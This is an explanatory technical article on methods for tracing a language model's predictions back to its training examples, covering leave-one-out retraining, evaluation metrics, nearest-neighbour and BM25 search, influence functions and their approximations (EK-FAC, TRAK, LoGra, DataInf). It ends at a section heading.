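# Gradient, representer-point and nearest-neighbour methods for finding the training examples behind a language model's prediction

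## What does it mean for a training example to drive a prediction?

Training data attribution traces a model's output back to examples in its training data. A developer may use it to find where a language model picked up a false claim, or which documents led it to produce toxic text. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also lists selecting better training data and paying people who contributed data as uses. An attribution method starts from a query, which is a prompt together with the output to be traced, and gives each training example a score. By the usual convention, a positive score marks a proponent, an example that makes the output more likely, and a negative score marks an opponent, an example that makes it less likely.

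### How training changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. A large model has billions of parameters, and training starts with them set to random values. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of texts, has the model predict each token from the tokens before it, and computes a loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.00, and one given 97% has a loss of 0.03.

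Next the program computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. It then moves the parameters a small distance the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here θ denotes the parameters, z the batch, L the loss and η the step size. Common optimisers rescale the gradient first. The step usually lowers the loss on the batch a little. It also changes the loss on other texts, because the model uses the same parameters for every text. This is how an example about one topic can affect a prediction about another.

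Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses a very large general corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million examples, and went through the whole corpus twice. Fine-tuning continues with the same kind of step on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. Most studies that trace facts use fine-tuning data because there is much less of it. Developers also save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints.

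Some attribution methods compare hidden states or embeddings instead of gradients. A hidden state is the vector that a layer of the model produces for one token. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. It can be an average of the model's hidden states for that text, or the output of a separate encoder, a model built to turn texts into vectors.

### Three questions behind one word

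A training example can drive a prediction in at least three senses. It has counterfactual influence if removing it and retraining the model would change the prediction. It gets credit to the extent that the steps on it in the actual training run lowered the loss on the query. It supports the prediction if it states or entails the fact in the output. A reader can judge support without access to the model, because support is a relation between two texts.

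An invented example shows how the three differ. The prompt is "The Orvik lighthouse is in the country of" and the model outputs "Norway". Four passages in the training data are relevant, and three of them are helpful. Assume that the first helpful passage raises the probability of "Norway" from 5% to 80%, the second raises it to 97%, and the third adds nothing, whatever order the three come in.

| Passage, in training order | Probability of "Norway" before and after its step | Final probability after retraining without it | States the fact? |
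|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry timetable from Bergen to Orvik, with fares in kroner | 5% → 80% | 85% | No |
| Copy of the timetable on another site | 80% → 97% | 85% | No |
| Encyclopaedia entry: "The Orvik lighthouse is in Norway" | 97% → 97% | 85% | Yes |
| Travel blog that places Orvik in Sweden | 97% → 85% | 97% | No |

Three reasonable meanings of "drove" pick out three different rows. If it means reducing the loss during training, the ferry timetable accounts for nearly all of the reduction, since the step on it took the loss from 3.00 to 0.22. If it means supporting the answer, only the encyclopaedia entry qualifies, though it changed nothing because the model already predicted "Norway" by the time it trained on the entry. If it means changing the final probability when removed, only the travel blog, an opponent, qualifies, since retraining without any one of the helpful passages leaves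 the probability at 85%.

Cases like the encyclopaedia entry arise in real experiments. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built a test by fine-tuning a pretrained model on sentences that state facts. They warned that if the model had already learned a fact in pretraining, the fine-tuning sentence taught it nothing, so no influence method should be expected to find that sentence. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found this problem with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. Without the benchmark's facts in its fine-tuning data, Llama already answered correctly 85.5% of the time, against 24.2% for the much smaller Pythia-1B. For most of those facts, Llama therefore has very little to learn from a fine-tuning passage that states the answer.

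There are also real passages like the timetable. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs Hawaii as Barack Obama's birthplace, which it may have learned from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. Their labels for real-world facts mostly cover literal statements, so a method that returns the Honolulu sentence may well get no credit.

### Why retraining does not settle the matter

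Counterfactual influence has an obvious test. Leave-one-out takes a training example zⱼ away, trains the model again, and compares the loss on the query z:

τ(zⱼ, z) = L(z; θ₋ⱼ) − L(z; θ)

The parameters θ come from training on the full training set, and θ₋ⱼ from training on the set without zⱼ. If the loss is higher with θ₋ⱼ than with θ, zⱼ is a proponent. To evaluate a method that needs less compute, researchers can calculate these loss differences for a small model and check how well the method's scores correlate with them.

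Leave-one-out retraining takes too much compute to be feasible for a large model. A complete leave-one-out table for the corpus of Chang and colleagues would take 365 million further pretraining runs, and they note that even one run is expensive. Using a small subset does not help much, because each example in it still needs its own run.

Retraining is noisy as well as expensive. Training involves random choices, mainly the initial values of the parameters and the order in which examples fall into batches, and a random seed fixes both. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. When someone removes an example and retrains, some of the change in the loss comes from the removal and some from random differences between the runs.

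Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how large the random part can be. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training image, using 150 handwritten digits in one experiment and 500 photographs in another. For each condition, they used the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs to test whether removing the training image had a nonzero effect on a test image. With a fresh initialisation for each run, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the removal did nothing, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

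Most of this noise came from the initialisation. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the starting parameters fixed and reshuffled only the batches, the average p-value fell to 0.025 for the digits, but only to 0.487 for the photographs. More complex networks did worse. Replacing the two-layer network with a vision transformer, again on the digits with only the batches reshuffled, raised the average to 0.786. None of these networks handled language and all the training sets were tiny, so the numbers should not be applied to a language model, although the sources of randomness are the same. The effect was stable for a small share of the pairs of training and test images, and Nguyen and colleagues advise using attribution only on such pairs.

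One partial remedy is to average the scores over several models trained on the same data, which takes several times the compute. Another is to narrow the question to a single training run, as Deng and colleagues do with trajectory-specific leave-one-out. This method keeps the initialisation and the sequence of batches fixed and drops the example at a particular point in the run. The result holds only for that run, so it falls between counterfactual influence and credit.

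Redundancy is a separate problem that neither averaging nor a fixed seed would fix. In the lighthouse case, each of the three helpful passages has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero because the other two make up for its absence. With all three removed, the model never gets above 5%. Popular facts appear many times in real corpora. In the real-fact portion of the test by Akyürek and colleagues, a query has 83 matching training examples on average (counting several versions of the same sentence with different words blanked out). A leave-one-out effect of zero therefore does not show that an example is irrelevant. Redundancy also means that individual effects do not add up to the group's effect. The three zeros in the table sum to zero, but removing all three passages has a very large effect. Many uses of attribution scores still add them up, although Deng and colleagues point out that this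 has no theoretical justification for several popular methods, including influence functions.

### Four families of score

Nobody can retrain a large model once for each training example, so researchers use an existing model to compute a substitute for the results of retraining. Four families of methods are relevant here.

- Influence functions estimate what a small change in the weight of one training example would do to the query, using gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.
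- TracIn compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the query at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results.
- Representer points rewrite the last layer of the model as a weighted sum over the training examples, which splits a prediction into one share per example.
- Nearest-neighbour search ranks training examples by their likeness to the query, either in their embeddings or in the words they share with it, for which the standard formula is BM25.

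Influence functions are meant to measure counterfactual influence, while TracIn is meant to measure credit, a distinction Akyürek and colleagues draw when explaining why they chose TracIn. Representer-point methods and nearest-neighbour search fit this distinction less neatly. Nearest-neighbour search relies on the intuition that influential training examples should resemble the query. Deng and colleagues say that versions of it that don't use the model are not, strictly speaking, data attribution. They class representer-point methods as similarity methods too.

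### How researchers grade the scores

Top-k removal is the most direct check after leave-one-out. It involves deleting the k examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retraining the model, and measuring how far the prediction moves. Jiao and colleagues planted false facts in a fine-tuning set, removed the top 10 examples for each affected entity, fine-tuned again, and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. Top-k removal measures counterfactual influence, and it handles redundancy better than leave-one-out if k is large enough to cover all the copies. If a fact appears 83 times and k is 10, even a perfect ranking could look useless because 73 copies would remain. A related measure, brittleness, is based on finding the smallest set of examples whose removal flips the prediction.

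The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also addresses counterfactual influence, but for random groups of training examples. The evaluator trains a model on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data. The method predicts each model's output on the query by summing its scores for the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A value of 1 means that the method ranked all the retrained models correctly, and a value near 0 means that it did no better than chance. Because the LDS depends only on rank, a method can score highly even when its estimates are far off in size. Summing the scores also assumes that the examples' effects add up. Deng and colleagues put the number of models required at tens to hundreds, whatever the size of the training set. That is far fewer than leave-one-out requires, but still too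 many for a large language model.

Chang and colleagues proposed the tail-patch score as a measure they could apply to a fully pretrained model. Starting from the final checkpoint, they take one extra training step on a single retrieved example, with the training settings unchanged, and record the change in the probability of the target text. They then average over the top 10 examples for each query and over all queries. Of the three questions, the score comes closest to answering the one about credit, but it measures a step that was not part of the original run. In the lighthouse case, the final model gives "Norway" a probability of 85%, and an extra step on the encyclopaedia entry could well raise it, although the entry earned no credit in the original run. We also can't learn much about removal from one extra step. In the digit experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, the average effect of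 an additional training step did not correlate with the average effect of leave-one-out.

The remaining two measures come from research on search engines. Both concern support and require a list of correct passages for each query. Akyürek and colleagues took theirs from a corpus with annotated facts. For ordinary web text, Chang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether a passage entails the fact. When they checked samples by hand, this judge was wrong on 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. Akyürek and colleagues use "proponent" for any training example that expresses the fact, while Chang and colleagues use it for whatever a method ranks at the top. An example can be a proponent in either sense without having affected the model at all.

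Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks only at the first correct passage in each ranking:

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank_q

Q is the set of queries, and rank_q is the position of the first correct passage for query q. If three queries have ranks of 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53.

Recall@k is calculated from the top k results, but papers define it in two ways. Chang and colleagues define Recall@10 as the share of queries with at least one correct passage in the top 10. The other definition is the share of all correct passages that appear in the top k. If three of a query's ten correct passages reach the top 50, the query scores 1 under the first definition and 0.3 under the second.

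Judging by their figures, Jiao and colleagues must define recall as the share of a query's correct passages that are retrieved. For BM25 on the Pythia-1B queries, they report a Recall@50 of 0.305 and an MRR of 0.771. If that recall meant that 30.5% of queries had a correct passage in the top 50, the MRR could not exceed 0.32, even if those queries all had a correct passage ranked first and every other query's first correct passage ranked 51st. The definition also affects the highest possible score. For a query with 83 correct passages, a perfect method has a Recall@10 of 1 when the measure counts queries and 0.12 when it counts passages.

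## How does nearest-neighbour search look for influential examples?

Nearest-neighbour search is the simplest of the four families. A program turns every training example into a vector once and stores the vectors for reuse. For each query, it creates a vector in the same way, compares it with every stored vector, and returns the k examples whose vectors are closest.

There are three common measures of closeness between a query vector h and a training vector h′:

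- Dot product: h · h′, the sum of the products of matching entries
- Cosine: (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖), the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors
- Euclidean distance: ‖h − h′‖, where a smaller value means a closer match

The choice between dot product and cosine similarity matters because the dot product grows with the length of the vectors. For a query at (1, 2) and training examples at (1, 2) and (6, 1), the dot products are 5 and 8, so (6, 1) ranks higher even though (1, 2) is identical to the query. The cosines are 1 and 0.59, so cosine similarity ranks the identical example higher.

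Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the dot product on classifiers for images, text and tables. With vectors from the last hidden layer, the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model had predicted 88.8% of the time on average for cosine similarity, 88.0% for Euclidean distance and only 57.9% for the dot product. The dot product can rank an example with a very long vector first for queries that it barely resembles.

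### Where the vectors come from

Nearest-neighbour search can compare texts using the studied model's hidden states. To get one vector per text, the user has to choose a layer and either select one token's hidden state or combine those of several tokens. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token's hidden state in the final layer and calls the resulting score RepSim, for representation similarity. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) includes both versions in its comparison.

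There is no agreed best layer. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, got the best results from the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, two models that read text in both directions. Akyürek and colleagues, working with mT5, got theirs from the embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token before the model considers context. An average of these vectors mostly records which words the text contains, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success comes from matching words. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021), a study of image classifiers, compares layers by label agreement, the share of test inputs whose nearest neighbour's label matches the network's prediction.

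Nearest-neighbour search can use a separate text encoder, trained for search and text comparison, which anyone can run over a training corpus without access to the studied model. Schoenegger and Roth use two with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-Embedding and a Llama-based encoder from Nvidia, which they picked for their scores on a general embedding benchmark. Google's Gecko is another such encoder. GTE-Small, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) test in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, is much smaller, with 30 million parameters, and produces vectors with 384 entries.

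**Shared words.** BM25 compares the words directly and needs no neural network. Apart from a constant, the version that Akyürek and colleagues use is:

score(z, q) = Σₜ log((N + 1) / Nₜ) × (k₁ + 1) f(z, t) / (k₁ (1 − b + b L(z)/L_avg) + f(z, t))

- The sum runs over the words t of the query q, including the words of the model's output.
- N is the number of training examples and Nₜ is the number that contain t. The logarithm gives a rare word more weight than a common one.
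- f(z, t) is the number of times t occurs in the training example z. If t is absent, it adds nothing.
- k₁ sets how quickly repetition stops paying. With k₁ = 1.5 and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten, and it never reaches 2.5.
- L(z) is the length of the example and L_avg is the average length. The setting b decides how much a long passage loses for its length, from nothing at b = 0 to the full proportion at b = 1.

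Akyürek and colleagues also add 1 to the fraction. Their sum covers every query word, whether or not the passage contains it, so this raises every passage's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

To apply the formula to the lighthouse example, suppose the corpus has 999 passages averaging nine words, k₁ is 1.5 and b is 0.75. The query is "The Orvik lighthouse is in the country of Norway". The ferry timetable reads "Ferry from Bergen to Orvik with fares in kroner", and the travel blog reads "The Orvik lighthouse is in Sweden". The fraction is 1 for each match in the timetable, which has the average length, and 1.18 for each match in the blog, which is shorter. The table counts each distinct query word once.

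| Query word | Passages that contain it | Logarithm | Timetable | Travel blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orvik | 4 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 6.50 |
| lighthouse | 10 | 4.61 | 0 | 5.42 |
| Norway | 20 | 3.91 | 0 | 0 |
| country | 50 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| the, is, in, of | 900 each | 0.11 each | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Total | | | 5.63 | 12.29 |

BM25 scores the blog more than twice as high as the timetable, even though the timetable did most to teach the model its answer and training on the blog made that answer less likely. The encyclopaedia entry, "The Orvik lighthouse is in Norway", would rank first with a score of 16.89, although the training step on it changed nothing. In this case, BM25 is therefore good at finding text that supports the answer but poor at finding the examples that influenced the model.

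Different measures of similarity rank training examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth compared rankings based on hidden states, encoders, shared words and gradients across seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Agreement between these groups of methods was low overall and depended heavily on the task.

### Why similar examples might be influential

Nearest-neighbour search assumes that influential examples resemble the query, and does not measure their effect on the model. The assumption is plausible because if two texts have similar hidden states, the remaining layers process them in much the same way, so a training step that changes the output for one will tend to change the output for the other. But Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, warn that there is no guarantee that similarity reflects influence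 at all.

Rajani and colleagues ran an early test of the assumption on language data, using natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs and counted how often each pair appeared among the 16 nearest neighbours of other training pairs. Then they removed the 10% retrieved most often and trained again from the start. Performance fell by 4.6% on average, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number of pairs at random. When they removed 30%, performance fell by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random removal.

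The experiment measured performance over the whole test set after removing pairs that were neighbours to many others. The result suggests that pairs in crowded regions matter to the model in general, but it doesn't show that the neighbours of one particular query drove the prediction on that query. It therefore doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that a prediction is closely tied to the neighbours of the test example.

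Hanawa and colleagues studied similarity for a different reason. They wanted explanations that would convince users, such as an earlier picture of a cat to explain why a classifier labelled a new picture "cat". Their class test follows from this aim, since a picture of a dog would be a confusing explanation for that label. A convincing neighbour may have had no effect on the model, so a high score on the test is weak evidence of influence.

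### What the score leaves out

BM25 and separate encoders rank the training examples without using the studied model. Different models trained on the same corpus would therefore get the same list for the same prompt and answer, as would a model with random parameters. Hanawa and colleagues test for this by ranking the training examples once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialised one, and they reject a score if the two rankings are strongly correlated. A score computed from the raw inputs fails this test because the correlation is exactly 1. Jiao and colleagues list BM25 as a "non-attribution" baseline, and they put RepSim in the same class although it uses the model.

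RepSim has other gaps, which are easiest to see in a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies a feature vector x by a matrix of weights and turns the results into probabilities. For two examples, the dot product of their gradients splits into two factors:

∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) = (r · r′)(x · x′)

Here r is the residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Hanawa and colleagues derive the same identity for cosines. Plain similarity keeps the factor x · x′ and drops r · r′, which contains the information about labels and errors.

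Suppose that the only possible answers are Norway and Sweden, and that the model gives "Norway" a probability of 85% on the query. The query's residual for the output "Norway" is then (−0.15, 0.15). Take three training passages that are equally similar to the query, each with x · x′ = 1:

- One has the label "Norway", and the model gives that label 85%. The gradient dot product is 0.045, so a training step on this passage would lower the loss on the query.
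- One has the label "Sweden", and the model gives that label 15%. The result is −0.255, which makes the passage an opponent, and a strong one.
- One has the label "Norway", and the model already gives that label 99.9%. The result is 0.0003, because there is almost nothing left to learn from the passage.

Plain similarity gives all three the same score. The same problem arises in neural networks. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) splits their influence functions into a similarity term and two loss terms, one for each of the two examples being compared.

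A negative cosine means that two vectors point in different directions. It doesn't show that an example is an opponent, because a strong opponent usually resembles the query closely, as the travel blog does. BM25 scores can't be negative.

A language model's label is itself text, so a search can include it. Akyürek and colleagues put the input and output words of each example into one bag before they apply BM25. This helps only partly, because a passage's score rises if it contains the right answer, such as "Norway", but doesn't fall if it contains a wrong one, such as "Sweden". Safety data poses a similar difficulty. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested how well each method found them. In a harder version, they added refusals to toxic prompts, which look like the unsafe examples but teach the model the opposite behaviour. They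 report that data attribution methods performed substantially worse in this version, so computing gradients doesn't remove the difficulty.

A user can also check the labels separately after the search, as Rajani and colleagues did to find annotation errors. They gave 10% of their training pairs wrong labels, then flagged a pair whenever it was the nearest neighbour of a held-out example but its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and they included 73% of all the errors. When the researchers instead checked pairs in order of training loss, highest first, they had to go through about 65% of the training data to find as many errors.

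Leaving out the fit also has an advantage. Li and colleagues followed several scores through fine-tuning and found that RepSim stayed accurate as the models converged, while the gradient-based scores were poor and unstable. However, they measured accuracy by whether the top-ranked example came from the same category as the query, which suits a similarity score.

### What speaks for it

The search is very fast. Pezeshkpour and colleagues timed it for BERT on a graphics card from 2015. Influence-function scores over the top five layers took about five minutes per query, while similarity scores took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For a test set of 1,821 sentences, they put the total at about six days for influence functions and 0.2 seconds for similarity. The gap is much smaller when influence functions cover only the last layer, since computing those scores took under a hundredth of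 a second per query.

Similarity search also needs less storage. The largest gradient vectors that Sun and colleagues tested have 18,432 entries, 48 times as many as a GTE-Small vector. At four bytes per entry, storing a vector for each of the 365 million examples in the corpus of Chang and colleagues would take about 0.6 terabytes with GTE-Small and 27 terabytes with these gradients. Vectors from a separate encoder also work for any model trained on the corpus, whereas hidden states require a new pass over the data for each model. But the encoder's vectors don't reflect the task or the model, which is why Sun and colleagues train an encoder to predict influence instead.

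Hidden states reflect what a model has learned. Hanawa and colleagues ranked training examples by cosine similarity in the last hidden layer, using a trained network and a random one, and found the two rankings nearly unrelated. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the same for BERT, with average correlations of 0.045 and 0.018 on two datasets. Passing this randomisation test shows only that the ranking depends on the model's parameters.

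Stronger evidence comes from cases in which neighbours exposed a shortcut the model had learned. Rajani and colleagues trained BERT with additional sentence pairs, which annotators had edited slightly to change the correct label. BERT then misclassified as a contradiction a test pair it had previously got right. Most of the nearest neighbours they show for that pair had "not" in the second sentence and the label "contradiction". A separate method for weighing the words of an input confirmed that "not" contributed most to the wrong answer. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs that contain a negation had also dropped by 10%.

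Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with a general sentence encoder on one such shortcut. Models trained on sentence pairs often predict entailment just because the two sentences share many words. For test pairs on which BERT made this mistake, they measured the word overlap within the training pairs that each method retrieved. The top neighbour by cosine had an average overlap of 0.56 with BERT's hidden states and 0.38 with the general encoder, which had not gone through the same fine-tuning. Random training pairs averaged 0.40, so the general encoder did no better than chance at finding examples of the shortcut.

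## How do influence functions and TracIn estimate influence?

Gradients contain information about labels and errors that plain similarity leaves out. Influence functions use gradients to estimate counterfactual influence, and TracIn uses them to estimate credit.

### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model, often using tiny datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to modern machine learning. They make a very small change to a training example's weight and use calculus to work out the effect, rather than removing the example and retraining.

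Let z be a training example, q the query and n the number of training examples.

1. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ; θ). At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Give z a small extra weight ε. The new optimum θ̂(ε) minimises R(θ) + ε L(z; θ). Because z already has a weight of 1/n in the average, setting ε to −1/n removes it.
3. The gradient must also be zero at the new optimum: ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z; θ̂(ε)) = 0.
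4. Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(z; θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian of R. Solving it gives the rate at which the parameters move: dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂).
5. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate −∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂).

Multiplying this rate by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

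The left-hand side is the leave-one-out effect, which is positive for a proponent. Koh and Liang define their score as the rate in step 5, so it is negative for a proponent.

The Hessian H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹ makes the estimated parameter movement small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would soon raise the loss on the rest of the training data, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

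Koh and Liang show why H⁻¹ matters with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. After they put H⁻¹ back, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

### What the derivation assumes

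The derivation assumes a small change, a true optimum and a Hessian that has an inverse.

A simple average shows how the estimate becomes inaccurate when the change is not small. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and fits it to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The optimum is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the actual shift is −2. With a thousand numbers, the estimate would be 0.1% too small. One example in a large corpus has a very small weight, so this assumption is the least troubling of the three for single examples, but removing a large group of examples is a bigger change.

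The other two assumptions fail for language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so ∇R isn't zero and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. A large network also has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, so there is no unique optimum. The loss is flat between these settings, so the Hessian may have no inverse.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang tested damping on an image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes after removal. They measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch, which avoids the noise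 from random initial values and makes the test easier. Later studies found influence functions inaccurate for larger networks.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proposes a different target. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopted it for language models. The target is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the final parameters, wherever training stopped, and asks how they would move if one gave some weight to the loss on z while penalising two things: changes in the model's outputs on the training data, and distance from the current parameters. The resulting score is:

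∇L(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, computed as if the model's outputs were a linear function of its parameters near their current values. It never has negative curvature, so G + λI, where I is the identity matrix, always has an inverse.

The PBRF is well defined for a model that has not finished training, but it describes a small adjustment to a trained model rather than a second training run. Grosse and colleagues expect the influence score to miss major reorganisations inside a network during training. They test how closely their estimates match the PBRF, but do not establish how well the PBRF matches what happens in training.

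### Replacing the Hessian

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of p³ operations. For this model that is 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 30,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. The score requires only the vector H⁻¹v, where v = ∇L(q), and a program can multiply H by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. The program approximates H⁻¹v by starting from r₀ = v and computing rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁ until the result settles, after scaling the loss so that the sequence converges. If H were the number 0.5 and v were 1, the sequence would run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. The stochastic version, called LiSSA, estimates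 H from a random sample of training examples at each step. The program then takes the dot product of the resulting vector with each training gradient. LiSSA often takes thousands of steps and must be rerun for every query.

Grosse and colleagues instead use **EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation of G that they fit once per model and use for all queries. It relies on the fact that a neural network layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights. For one token, the gradient of those weights is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient s at its output, meaning that each entry is one number from a times one from s.

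The method first ignores interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of G. It then treats a and s as independent, which lets it replace each block with two much smaller matrices, the averages of aaᵀ and ssᵀ, and invert them separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 34 million.

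Treating a and s as independent gives the wrong amount of curvature in many directions. EK-FAC keeps the directions (eigenvectors) implied by the two small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one from the gradients. This adds about 17 million numbers for the layer in the example. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients. For the language model, however, the PBRF values were approximations from many optimisation steps. The study also covers only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights, and leaves out the attention layers.

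**TRAK and LoGra.** Another way to shrink the problem is to shorten the gradients. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, multiply each gradient by a random matrix P that reduces it from p entries to k. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve dot products. The model then becomes, in effect, a logistic regression whose inputs are the projected gradients, and logistic regression has a well-tested formula for removing an example. For one model, the score is:

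φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p_z)

- φ(z) is the projected gradient of the model's log-odds for the correct output on z.
- Φ stacks the projected gradients of all the training examples. ΦᵀΦ records how these gradients vary together and takes the place of the Hessian. It has only k² entries.
- p_z is the probability that the model gives to the correct output on z. An example that the model already predicts with 99.9% confidence has its score multiplied by 0.001.

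Park and colleagues note that the same formula follows from an influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The full method also averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Different checkpoints from one run can replace the separate models to save compute.

Choosing k involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) reports that the running time of TRAK's projection rises substantially with k. But *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that if k is too small, influential examples can become impossible to tell apart from unrelated ones, because projection shrinks the scores of influential examples more.

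LoGra, the method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), reduces the compute and memory needed for projection by using the same outer-product structure as EK-FAC. It projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, without forming the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, reducing each side to 64 numbers produces a projected gradient of 4,096 entries and requires two matrices with about 524,000 entries in total. A single dense matrix that projected the full gradient to the same size would have about 69 billion entries. The paper reports accuracy competitive with more compute-intensive methods on models with billions of parameters.

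**DataInf.** Fine-tuning offers a further shortcut, because developers often use LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *DataInf* (2023) is designed for this case. It approximates each layer's Hessian as the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training gradients gᵢ, plus damping, and then swaps two operations. Instead of inverting the average, it averages the inverses. The inverse of one term has an exact formula:

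(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ v = (1/λ) (v − gᵢ (gᵢ · v) / (λ + gᵢ · gᵢ))

The program therefore needs only dot products between gradients, not a large matrix or a long series of steps. In effect, the score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, minus a correction for what both share with the other training gradients.

Swapping the order of averaging and inversion introduces an error. For a single parameter and two training examples with squared gradients of 1 and 3, without damping, the inverse of the average is 0.5 and the average of the inverses is 0.67. With λ = 10, they are 0.083 and 0.084. Strong damping makes this error very small, but it also makes the matrix closer to a multiple of the identity, so the correction for other examples has less effect on the ranking.

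All of these approximations still need the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues point out that calculating them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and they tried two ways of reducing the work. One was to filter the corpus with a variant of BM25 and score only the 10,000 best matches for each query. This biases the results towards texts that share words with the query, and can hide cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common. The other was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them at once. This method needs no filter, and they used it for most of their findings.

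### Deriving TracIn

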